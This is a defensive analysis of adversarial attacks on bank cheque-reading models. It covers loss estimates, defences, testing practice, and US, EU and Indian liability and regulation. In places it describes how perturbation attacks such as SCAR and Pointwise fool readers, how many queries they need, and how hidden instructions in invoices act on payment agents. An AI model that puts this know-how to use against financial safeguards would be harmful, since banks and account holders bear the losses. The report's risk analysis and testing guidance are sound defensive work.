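When a model wrongly accepts a cheque or payment, the bank loses money only if the criminal takes it out before someone notices. A rough estimate of the loss therefore needs four numbers:

expected loss = attempts × chance of a wrong acceptance × chance that the money leaves before detection × average gain

Suppose criminals try the 2020 attack on cheque readers 1,000 times. In that experiment, the software misread about 13% of the cheques with high confidence. If the money leaves in 20% of those cases and each one gains $300, the expected loss is

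1,000 × 0.13 × 0.20 × $300 = $7,800

The bank would wrongly accept 130 cheques and lose money on 26 of them.

| Factor | Value | Basis | Safeguards that can lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | Invented | Limits on the number of deposits, checks on new accounts |
| Wrong acceptance | 13% | Laboratory result | Changes to the model, duplicate detection, review before acceptance |
| Money leaves before detection | 20% | Assumed | Holds, matching against the issuer's list, later review |
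| Average gain | $300 | Largest gain in the published examples | Limits on the value of deposits |

### Why a laboratory rate is not a field rate

The 13% comes from tests in which researchers altered digital images and ran them through their own copy of the software, where they could see its confidence scores and make thousands of queries per cheque. A criminal attacking a bank's live system would probably succeed less often. The 13% may also include cheques that the software read as less than their true value, which would gain the depositor nothing.

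Two industry figures cannot replace the 13%, because nearly all the fraud they cover is presumably ordinary fraud. ABA Banking Journal (2019) reports that US banks stopped $13.8 billion of the $15.1 billion in cheque fraud attempted in 2018, or 91%. AFP (2026), an association of corporate finance staff, surveyed 465 professionals and reports that about 20% of fraud attempts succeed across all types of payment.

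The 2018 figure allows a rough comparison with forgery. A thousand forged cheques for $10,000 each total $10 million. If banks fail to stop 9% of that, they lose $900,000, about 115 times the loss from the misreading attack, mostly because each forged cheque is worth much more.

The attacker also has costs. Balkanski and colleagues needed about 10,000 queries for each high-confidence success. If each query cost a tenth of a cent, 1,000 searches of that length would cost $10,000, more than the $7,800 they would bring in.

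Multiplying averages can give the wrong expected loss if the factors are related. Suppose half of the wrong acceptances gain $100 and the money leaves in 36% of cases, while the other half gain $500 but attract more attention, so the money leaves in only 4%. The average gain is still $300 and the money still leaves in 20% of cases overall, but the expected loss is $3,640 instead of $7,800.

A bank should estimate its losses from its own records where it can, because published national totals vary widely. FedPayments Improvement's *Today's Payments Fraud Landscape* cites cheque fraud losses of $33.6 billion at US institutions in 2025. *Proposed House Bill Aims to Expand Holds for Suspected Fraudulent Checks and Wires* (Gorshein, Nionakis and colleagues, 2026) cites $1.3 billion for 2023 and 2024. The bank should also subtract what it recovers. In the AFP survey, 30% of the organisations that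 experienced fraud recovered more than three-quarters of the lost money, and 20% recovered none.

### Training on adversarial examples

In adversarial training, developers run a search for a small change to each training image that is likely to make their model misread it. They then adjust the model to read the altered image correctly, and repeat the process as new weaknesses appear.

Training on adversarial examples helps most against the kinds of change it includes. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 image-recognition models and found that further training of this kind helped one type of model cope with changes in structure but not colour. Increasing scale brought modest gains. Ten times as much training data lowered the attacks' success rate by 3.2% on average, and a model ten times as large lowered it by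 13.4%.

Gilmer and colleagues showed that a defence can fail completely against changes it was not built to resist. They tested the best defended model for reading handwritten digits at the time, altering only the background of each image so that the digit stayed clear to a person. The model failed on every image. A cheque reader trained to resist altered stroke edges might likewise remain vulnerable to a stray line.

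Adversarial training can also make a model worse at its normal work. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) describes this as a continuing problem and summarises two explanations. One is that accuracy and robustness inevitably conflict for some kinds of data. The other is that models rely on patterns that help with ordinary images but are easy to disturb, so a model that stops using them loses useful information. Newer training methods try to balance accuracy and robustness.

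Another option for vision-language models is to use more computation on each answer. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that this can make them considerably more robust if their training has prepared them to benefit from it. But it also cites work in which extra computation increased the risk when attackers could see the model's reasoning or the model acted on its own.

### Cleaning the input

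A bank can also try to remove the perturbation before the model reads the image. Binarisation is a simple way to do this, but it does not stop SCAR. More elaborate methods use a diffusion model, which is trained to remove noise from images. They add random noise to mask the perturbation, then remove the noise and, ideally, the perturbation with it.

Some results look very good. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) reports a diffusion cleaner that left a model 92.5% accurate on ordinary small pictures and 81.2% accurate on attacked ones. But *FlowPure* (2025) says researchers have frequently overestimated diffusion cleaners. The random noise makes it hard for an attacker to calculate which changes to a picture will fool the model, so a weak attack can fail and make the defence seem stronger than it is.

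Stronger tests have produced much lower figures. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that robustness fell to 16.8% when researchers controlled the randomness. A small test in *Keep It Real* (2025) used 64 images that the defended model had classified correctly. After 100 rounds of attack, the model's worst-case accuracy was 14.1%, or nine images. These tests used different cleaners and attacks, so the figures are not directly comparable with the 81.2%. The attackers also had far more access and computing power than most criminals would.

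Cleaning rarely restores the original image. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that cleaners mostly smooth a perturbation instead of reversing it. On a cheque, smoothing might erase the short stroke that distinguishes a 7 from a 1. None of these studies tested cheques, so a bank would have to measure how many genuine amounts the cleaner damages.

### Independent readings

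The 2020 experiment is still the best evidence that comparing the amount in numerals with the amount in words protects commercial cheque software, because SCAR succeeded far less often on cheques than on single digits. In the high-confidence successes, having to attack the words as well as the numerals made the search more than six times as long.

The comparison gives less protection if the attacker has copies of both models, as Balkanski and colleagues did. Buying the two readers from different suppliers could help, since the attacker would have to obtain both products. But this would cost more, and if the readers often disagreed on genuine cheques, clerks would have more cheques to check. A bank that uses a vision-language model can at least give it each amount as a separate image, but has to make sure that each crop contains the whole amount.

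### Limiting queries and withholding scores

Withholding confidence scores removes the feedback SCAR needs, and limiting deposits slows its search. At ten deposits a day, the roughly 10,400 queries that an average high-confidence success requires would take almost three years.

An attacker with a private copy of the software avoids both restrictions. Some attacks also need few queries. Gilmer and colleagues drew lines at random angles across digits and needed a median of six queries to make the defended reader misread one. The lines were easy to see, and any wrong digit counted as a success, so six queries would not be enough to plan a matching error on a cheque.

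Hiding the model's scores does not stop every attack either. Pointwise, which scatters random specks on the image, needs only the model's answer. In the 2020 study, it fooled one network on about 85% of digits and another on about 98% of letters, though it changed more pixels than SCAR. The card-payment attack FRAUD-RLA learned only from whether payments were accepted or refused.

The bank can still use the scores internally to decide which cheques need review, but a language model may report high confidence in a wrong answer.

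### Robustness that costs ordinary accuracy

Gilmer and colleagues argue that a defence can make fraud easier if it increases ordinary errors. Their simplest attacker alters nothing and submits inputs until the model gets one wrong. If a defence raises the error rate on ordinary cheques from 1% to 2%, this attacker can expect 20 errors in 1,000 attempts instead of 10. Many of the defences they reviewed had raised error rates on unaltered inputs. They conclude that anyone using such a defence should assume it makes the system less secure.

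Goodfellow disagrees with his co-authors on this point. He argues that the right balance depends on how often attackers are present, and that it is usually unrealistic to assume that they are always there or never there. If *p* is the share of inputs that come from an attacker, then

total error rate = (1 − *p*) × ordinary error rate + *p* × error rate under attack

Suppose a bank's current reader misreads 1% of ordinary cheques and 13% of adversarial ones, while a hardened reader misreads 2% and 5%. The hardened reader makes fewer errors overall only if more than one cheque in nine is adversarial. In a real comparison that Goodfellow cites, one defended image model was better than an undefended one only if at least 7.1% of inputs were attacks. Another defended model was not the best choice at any share of attacks.

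Counting all errors equally may not suit a bank, because an attacker chooses the profitable ones. If each successful attack in the invented example costs ten times as much as an ordinary misreading, the hardened reader becomes worthwhile when about 1.2% of cheques are adversarial. Goodfellow's approach is more useful to a bank because it can include the bank's own costs and attack rates. But no adversarial cheque has been publicly confirmed, so the present share is probably far below 1.2%. A bank using his method with these figures would keep the more accurate reader, as his co-authors advise.

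### Matching cheques against the issuer's list

A safeguard outside the model can work even when the model is wrong, because it uses information that the attacker's image does not affect. In positive pay, for example, a business sends its bank a list, typically daily, of the cheques it has issued. FedPayments Improvement describes lists with each cheque's serial number, amount and often payee. When a cheque arrives for payment, the paying bank compares it with the list.

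The list would expose the misread $401 cheque. The software read $701, but the list shows $401 for that serial number, so the bank can stop the payment without knowing why the amounts differ. The same comparison catches a washed cheque that the software reads correctly. In a FedPayments Improvement case study, a thief stole a $14,750 cheque and changed the payee. The system flagged the new name, and the bank returned the cheque.

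Positive pay protects only customers who give the bank a list of the cheques they have issued. If the list omits payees, the bank can still accept a cheque on which a thief has changed only the name, and FinCEN found that thieves changed the name most often. Checking the name may also depend on a model. Citizens Business Bank's *Payee Positive Pay* describes using an "optical engine" to compare the name on the cheque with the one on the list. An attacker could in principle make that software misread the name, although no one appears to have published such an attack.

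The business has to keep the list accurate. If it forgets to add a cheque, its supplier may have to wait while someone resolves the mismatch. ICBA's *Check Fraud: Detection Mechanisms* (2024), a guide from a trade association for US community banks, explains that the business receives an alert and chooses whether to pay or return the cheque. A business that approves cheques without reading the alerts loses the protection.

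### Detecting duplicates

Duplicate detection compares a new deposit with cheques that banks have already received. It can stop a second deposit of the same cheque even if the software detects no flaws in the image. FedPayments Improvement's *Combating Deposit Fraud* recommends both duplicate detection and data sharing between institutions. The ICBA guide describes software that searches shared records by routing number, account number, cheque number and amount.

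The duplicate check does not catch a fraudulent cheque that appears only once, or a counterfeit with an unused number. It may also miss a duplicate if the other bank does not share its data, or if the search requires the amounts to match exactly and one was misread. Customers sometimes deposit the same cheque twice by accident, so a bank should not treat every match as fraud.

### Holds and deposit limits

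A hold gives people time to find a mistake before the depositor can withdraw the money. If holds lowered the chance of the money leaving from 20% to 5%, the expected loss in the example would fall from $7,800 to $1,950, even with the same cheque reader.

US banks must usually make cheque deposits available within two business days, according to CSBS, which represents state bank regulators. They can extend this limit in some circumstances, generally by one business day for cheques drawn on the same bank and by five for others. Gorshein and colleagues report that banks often have to release the money before their fraud staff have finished checking the deposit. A bill that passed a House committee in June 2026 would allow longer holds when a bank reasonably suspects fraud, based on objective signs in the particular transaction.

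Longer holds hurt honest customers who need the money. In June, US senator Fetterman (2026) asked the Federal Reserve to shorten waits for both cheques and direct deposits, citing a survey in which 78% of Americans said they would face financial hardship if their pay arrived a week late. According to the same letter, only 3% are paid by paper cheque, so the survey is better evidence about slow payments generally than about cheque holds. Still, a short delay can be serious for someone paid by cheque.

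Holds also fail if nobody checks the payment while the money is frozen. A business that compares its records with its bank statement once a month could easily miss a $300 overpayment until after the hold ends, when the thief can withdraw the money.

Deposit limits cap how much a thief can gain, and limits on the number of cheques reduce how many attempts a thief can make. FedPayments Improvement suggests setting limits and holds according to risk, which would let a long-standing customer deposit more than someone who opened an account last week. But a $5,000 limit would not stop a $401 cheque from being read as $701, and a thief with several accounts can spread larger sums among them. In the Federal Reserve Financial Services survey, 51% of institutions said they had identified mule accounts only after losses.

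An honest customer with an unusually large cheque may have to visit a branch. One credit union in the survey complained that more secure systems put "more inconvenience" on account holders. The ICBA guide advises banks to weigh cheque-cashing limits against the risk of annoying customers.

### Human review

A clerk who looks at the adversarial cheque should still see $401. Reviewers can also use information that isn't on the cheque. FedPayments Improvement describes a bank whose software flagged several cheques for more than $20,000 because their numbers, amounts and payees were unusual for the customer. An analyst noticed the signatures were wrong and contacted the customer, who had not written the cheques.

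Banks cannot afford to have people examine every cheque, so they often send clerks only those that software flags as suspicious. A cheque that the software misreads with high confidence may therefore never reach a clerk. One remedy is to have clerks also review a random sample of accepted cheques.

Suppose clerks check a random 5% of accepted cheques and always notice a wrong amount. They would catch only six or seven of the 130 wrong acceptances in the example, but their chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.95¹³⁰, or about 99.9%. Even after 20 wrong acceptances, the chance is 64%. Checking a small sample therefore prevents few losses directly, but it can reveal a repeated attack early enough for the bank to stop the rest.

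Human review is much less reliable against a good forgery, which can fool the clerk too. It also delays genuine deposits and takes up staff time. A clerk who sees the software's answer before looking at the cheque may tend to agree with it, so the bank could ask clerks to record their own reading first.

### Testing with permission

A bank can test its own system by attacking a copy of it, as Balkanski and colleagues did with licensed software. The bank should agree in writing which systems the testers may attack, how many attempts they may make, and how they will store and delete the altered images. The supplier's licence must also allow the test. The testers should use test accounts and an isolated copy of the system, because a cheque deposited in the live system could reach another bank that has not agreed to take part.

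Testers should first evaluate the cheque reader alone, then the whole process from the customer's photograph to the release of the money. The first result shows whether someone can fool the model, and the second shows whether the other safeguards would prevent a loss. Testing only the reader could make a well-protected bank look vulnerable, and could miss weaknesses in how the systems pass information to each other.

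Gilmer and colleagues recommend that researchers describe a realistic attacker and justify every limit they place on that attacker. For a cheque system, a useful report would give:

- what the testers knew about the models, how many queries they used, and whether they could see confidence scores;
- how they chose the original cheques and what changes they allowed, including whether the changes had to survive a camera;
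- how often both readings gave the same wrong amount, and how often the bank's actual threshold accepted it;
- how much money each error would have gained, which later safeguard caught it, and how long that took;
- how many ordinary cheques the system misread or sent to clerks, before and after any new defence.

The number of test cheques also matters. If an attack fails on all 100 cheques, its true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. In general, after *n* failures and no successes, the upper limit is about 3 ÷ *n*. A bank that wants good evidence of a rate below 0.1% therefore needs about 3,000 cheques, and these must resemble the ones a criminal would choose.

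A low success rate may also mean that the testers used a weak attack. Gilmer and colleagues cite three papers that together showed 18 published defences to be less robust than their designers had reported. One warning sign is that a defence seems to do better against a more powerful attacker. If testers with white-box access succeed on 5% of cheques and testers with black-box access succeed on 13%, the white-box testers must have missed something, because they could have used the black-box method too. Testers should also know about any defence and try to get around it, as a determined criminal would.

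## Who bears the loss and what regulators require

If a US bank pays $701 on a $401 cheque, the person who wrote it can normally get the extra $300 back, and the depositary bank usually bears the loss. If the signature is forged, the paying bank usually bears the loss. No US banking rule appears to require banks to test their cheque readers against adversarial examples. A European Union law mentions such attacks but does not cover cheque readers.

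### The $401 cheque in US law

Most cheque disputes in the United States are settled under the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states enact with small variations, and Regulation CC, which is federal. Section 3-114 of the Code covers cheques with contradictory terms. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 3-114* has the usual wording, under which typed terms prevail over printed ones, handwritten terms over both, and words over numbers.

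Courts can apply the rule that words override numerals even when the words look like the mistake. Adams Drafting's *The Texas Court of Appeals on Words-and-Digits Inconsistency* describes a loan note that gave the sum as $1,700,000 in numerals and as one million seven thousand dollars in words. The court held that the principal was $1,007,000, which was $693,000 less than the numerals, and refused to consider outside evidence. A bank that pays by the numerals can therefore pay the wrong sum on a mismatched cheque even if its software reads every digit correctly.

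On the $401 cheque the words and numerals agree, so there is no conflict for section 3-114 to resolve. The writer ordered the bank to pay $401, and a misreading by software does not change the order. Under section 4-401, a bank may charge an account only for what the customer authorised, so the paying bank must put back $300. If the bank bounced another cheque because that $300 was missing, it may owe damages for that too.

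The paying bank can then claim the $300 from the depositary bank, which normally reads the amount and encodes it, attaching the figure in a form that other banks' machines can use. Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 4-209*, anyone who encodes information on a cheque, or "with respect to" one, guarantees to the later banks that it is correct. If a customer does the encoding, the depositary bank gives the same guarantee, so it cannot avoid the claim by showing that the figure came from the customer's phone. The paying bank can recover its loss, expenses and lost interest.

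Regulation CC contains a similar guarantee in section 229.34. *Availability of Funds and Collection of Checks* (Federal Register, 2017) extended the regulation's existing guarantees to cheques that banks collect electronically. The official commentary in BankersOnline's *Sec. 229.34* lists encoding among those guarantees. If a bank waits more than 30 days to give notice of a claim, the amount it recovers can be reduced by whatever the delay cost the other side.

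The depositary bank can try to take the $300 back from the depositor, but a thief will have emptied the account. If the payer and payee use the same bank, that bank has no other bank to claim from. Whether the software supplier shares the loss depends on its contract with the bank.

### How long the customer has to complain

Section 4-406 of the Code requires customers to check their statements promptly and report forged signatures and alterations. A customer who doesn't report the first cheque within a reasonable time, at most 30 days, can lose the right to recover on later cheques by the same thief. After a year without a report, the customer normally loses the claim altogether, even if the bank was careless.

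No court appears to have decided whether these deadlines would apply to the $401 cheque. The Code defines an alteration of a completed cheque as an unauthorised change that "purports to modify" what someone owes. The image still shows $401 despite the changed pixels, so the writer could argue that nobody altered the cheque and that the bank charged the wrong amount. If that argument succeeded, the Code's general three-year limit would apply instead. The bank could answer that someone changed the pixels to make it pay more.

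The answer matters more to the customer than to the banks, because the depositary bank also guarantees that a cheque has not been altered and would bear the loss either way. Many account agreements set shorter deadlines than the Code does, and courts have often enforced them.

### Altered cheques and forged signatures

The table shows who normally pays if everyone complained in time, nobody was careless and the depositor has disappeared with the money.

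| What happened | Writer pays | Who bears the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Software reads $401 as $701 | $401 | Depositary bank, $300 |
| The payee changes $100 to $5,000 | $100 | Depositary bank, $4,900 |
| A thief forges the signature on a stolen blank cheque for $5,000 | Nothing | Paying bank, $5,000 |

If a thief washes the cheque and also replaces the payee, the writer normally pays nothing and the depositary bank bears the full amount.

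The different treatment of forged signatures goes back to *Price v Neal*, an English case of 1762. The law makes the paying bank responsible for noticing a forgery because it has its customer's signature on file. The paying bank generally has until midnight on the next banking day to return the cheque. After that, it can claim from the depositary bank only if that bank knew about the forgery. The depositary bank bears the loss on an altered cheque because it dealt with the person who deposited it and had the first chance to examine the paper. Remote deposit weakens that reason because no bank employee sees the paper.

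Under these rules, the banks can dispute who bears the loss when a thief could have either washed a real cheque or printed a counterfeit. The law treats a counterfeit as a forged signature, so the paying bank bears the loss, whereas the depositary bank bears it for a washed cheque. Once the paper cheque is gone, the image may not show whether it was washed or counterfeit. Since 2019, section 229.38 of Regulation CC has presumed in such disputes that the cheque was altered, unless the evidence shows otherwise or the original is available to examine. The eCFR's *Availability of Funds and Collection of Checks (Regulation CC)* has the current text.

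Regulation CC also covers customers who deposit a cheque by phone photo and then deposit the paper cheque at a second bank. The bank that accepted the photo must generally compensate the second bank for its loss. The second bank cannot claim if the back of the cheque carried a restriction such as "for mobile deposit only", which should have warned it.

Carelessness can shift any of these losses. A business that leaves blank cheques unsecured may have to share the cost of a forgery with a bank that was also careless. Some account agreements also make a business bear any loss that positive pay would have prevented. A federal court in Minnesota enforced such a clause in 2010 against a company that had declined the service and then lost money on an altered cheque.

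Under the Code's definition of ordinary care, a bank that processes cheques automatically does not have to look at each one, provided that it follows its own procedures and these do not differ unreasonably from general banking practice. Paying an adversarial cheque that nobody looked at is therefore not automatically careless. A drawback of this definition is that the more banks rely on the same vulnerable software, the easier it is for each of them to show that relying on it is normal.

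A company whose software pays a manipulated invoice is in a weaker position than the cheque writer. Article 4A of the Code, which covers wire transfers and similar business payments, generally requires a company to honour a payment order that it authorised. If the company's own agent sent the order, the bank made no error and normally owes no refund.

### What US supervisors ask of banks' models

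The binding US rules contain little about models. Banks must operate safely and soundly, and they must follow procedures that let them form a reasonable belief that they know who each customer is, but neither rule prescribes a test for models. A supervisor could use the first rule against a bank that ignored repeated losses from a faulty cheque reader, and the second against one whose face check accepted obvious fakes.

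Regulators set out more detailed expectations in guidance. For 15 years the main document was SR 11-7, a 2011 Federal Reserve letter on managing the risk that a model is wrong or that staff misuse it. The Federal Reserve replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* on 17 April 2026. The FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Treasury bureau that supervises national banks, issued the same text.

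The new guidance describes good practice throughout a model's life. Before using a model, a bank should generally have people with enough expertise and independence examine its design and compare its outputs with actual outcomes. The bank should then monitor the model for declining performance. These principles also apply to software from outside suppliers, even if the supplier will not reveal the code. Banks should also consider what could make several models fail together. This describes the danger to CAR and LAR quite well, although the guidance's section on validation does not mention deliberate attacks.

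The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is voluntary, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it. Supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to a breach of law or an unsafe practice.

The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider them too new and fast-changing. It covers the kind of neural network that Balkanski and colleagues attacked, but not the language models that output matching amounts for mismatched cheques in the BNY study. If a bank replaces its old cheque reader with a language model, the new reader is out of scope, although the agencies still tell banks to choose suitable controls for such tools. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced plans to ask the public about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

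The OCC closed part of that gap on 4 November, when it published a framework for its examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the OCC's new name for artificial intelligence, following an executive order. The framework is aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems, and it covers uses including payments and fraud detection. It ties the strength of controls to what could go wrong, so a simple agent authorised to start payments may need more control than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk.

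Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, stresses that the framework creates no enforceable requirements. But some of the framework's suggestions fit these attacks better than the April guidance does. For example, it suggests that banks monitor both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm, and that they treat every permission an agent has as something an attacker might exploit.

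State regulators supervise about 79% of US banks, many of them small. In September, their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use to inspect banks' AI, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

In a letter of October 2024, New York's financial regulator warned companies about deepfakes and other AI-assisted fraud. It advised them to consider ways of confirming identity that a deepfake cannot imitate, such as digital certificates and physical security keys. The letter explains how companies can meet the state's cybersecurity regulation but adds no requirements of its own. The regulation requires institutions licensed by the department to assess their risks and run penetration tests every year.

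In 2025 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that publishes technical standards, published a classification of attacks on machine learning. It sorts them by the attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities, and by the stage at which the attack happens. Under this classification, the 2020 attack on cheque readers is a black-box evasion attack, and instructions hidden in an invoice are indirect prompt injection. The document also reviews defences and their limits. Following it is voluntary, but a bank could use it to specify in a contract which attacks a supplier must test for.

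### Which banking systems the EU's AI Act covers

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. US law has no binding rule of this kind. Where appropriate, these systems must have measures against poisoned training data and adversarial examples, which the article names. However, most systems that banks use against fraud are not classed as high-risk, so the article does not apply to them.

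Annex III of the European Union's *AI Act* lists the high-risk uses. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that the list is exhaustive, and reading cheques is not on it. Scoring a person's creditworthiness is on the list, but systems used to detect financial fraud are excepted, so a model that scores card payments for fraud is also outside it. A recital in the Act explains that credit scores affect people's access to money and essential services, and can lead to discrimination. Legislators were thinking about how a bank's decisions can harm customers, rather than about customers deceiving the bank.

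Whether Annex III covers an identity check depends on what the system does. It covers remote biometric identification, which picks a person out by comparing them with many others, but not a system whose only purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. Comparing a selfie with one passport photo falls under that exception. A bank that also searched for the selfie in a gallery of known fraudsters would need to check whether that search counts as remote biometric identification.

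A document reader can still fall within the rules as part of a larger system, because the draft guidelines treat several AI systems as one if their combined output materially influences a decision about a person. A model that reads payslips for an automated mortgage decision might count as high-risk, even though the same model reading invoices would not. *High Risk AI in Financial Services*, an article by the Irish law firm William Fry, gives the similar example of a pricing tool that becomes high-risk when a lender combines it with credit scoring. Having a clerk approve each decision does not by itself change the classification.

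Requiring credit scoring models to be robust makes sense, because the more realistic attacks in *FraudBench* worked on far more loan records than payment records.

Even the rules for Annex III do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Private systems already in use by then have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, which would give companies an accepted way to show that they comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management. For now, banks have no official standard for how much robustness Article 15 requires.

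The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks since January 2025, regardless of how the AI Act classifies their AI systems. It requires them to manage the risks of their computer systems, report major incidents, and test the systems behind critical or important functions at least once a year. Supervisors also select some banks for tests, at least every three years, in which specialists attack live systems as real attackers would. For important services, contracts with technology suppliers must include rights such as access and audit.

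This law does not mention adversarial examples, and a bank could meet the yearly requirement with conventional security tests that don't involve a model's inputs. But if a bank's risk assessment identifies manipulated images as a threat to a critical payment system, the bank would find it hard to justify leaving them out of the tests.

### India's rules for cheque images

India still clears large numbers of cheques, and banks exchange images of them through a national system overseen by the Reserve Bank of India. As in the United States, the amount in words counts if it differs from the amount in figures, under section 18 of the Negotiable Instruments Act of 1881. The Reserve Bank also requires customers to write a new cheque if they want to change the payee or the amount, so a visible correction to either is a reason to refuse payment.

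Under the 1881 Act, as amended in 2002, any difference between the "apparent tenor" of a cheque's image (roughly, what it appears to order) and that of the paper counts as a material alteration. The bank or clearing house that makes the image must ensure that the two match. This would cover an image of a ₹401 cheque edited to show ₹701. The rule fits an adversarial image badly, because the image still appears to order ₹401 and only the software reads it differently.

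India has also made positive pay a national service. Since January 2021, banks have had to offer it to every customer who writes cheques for ₹50,000 or more, and they may make it compulsory from ₹500,000. The clearing system itself compares the details, including the payee. Banks can use the system's dispute process for cheques of ₹50,000 or more only if they followed the positive pay rules. US banks sell positive pay mostly to businesses, so the Indian rule protects many more individuals. It does not protect small cheques, such as the one for ₹401.

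In October 2025 the Reserve Bank replaced batch clearing of cheques with continuous clearing during the day. If the paying bank does not respond by the evening deadline, the system treats the cheque as approved. A second phase, due in January 2026, would have cut the response time to three hours, but the Reserve Bank postponed it shortly beforehand. Faster clearing helps honest customers but gives the paying bank less time to have someone look at a suspicious image. A committee appointed by the Reserve Bank recommended in 2025 that financial institutions test their AI systems by attacking them, though its report does not bind banks.

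### Whether attacks on AI need rules of their own

Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have usable tools, even though recent federal guidance stopped short of setting rules. There is a good case for this view, because banks already have to control fraud however it happens, and the law on encoding makes the depositary bank pay for its reader's mistakes. Ordinary forgery also causes far larger known losses than adversarial examples, so a compulsory test of cheque readers could take money from more useful safeguards. A detailed rule written for the 2020 attack might already be out of date for banks that have moved to language models.

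Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, reports that regulators think generative AI is changing too fast for definitive guidance, but argues that banks must still face its risks. This is compatible with Harker's position. However, there is reason to doubt that a bank that conscientiously follows general guidance would find this kind of weakness.

General guidance relies heavily on comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes. Suppose a bank reads a million cheques a month and gets 1% of the amounts wrong. Ten successful adversarial cheques would raise the number of errors from 10,000 to 10,010, a change too small to stand out in a monthly report. Testing the model on past cheques also helps little if nobody has yet attacked the bank. Someone has to create adversarial inputs to test the model, and neither the April guidance's description of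 validation nor the binding US rules call for this.

Liability may not give banks enough reason to test a product that many of them buy. Suppose that a flaw in one cheque reader would cost each of 1,000 banks $7,800, and that a thorough test costs $100,000. No single bank would pay for the test, although together they stand to lose $7.8 million. Small banks may also lack the expertise to test the reader, or a licence that allows testing.

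This supports testing each widely used product once more than it supports requiring every bank to attack its own copy. The April guidance already accepts validation by outside parties, so banks could share the results of one test if each checked that its own settings and later safeguards matched the test conditions. Regulators could ask banks for this evidence without prescribing a particular attack, much as Article 15 identifies the threat and leaves the method to the developer. The case for testing is strongest for face checks and payment agents, because criminals have already defeated a bank's face check and an agent can send money before anyone reviews its decision.
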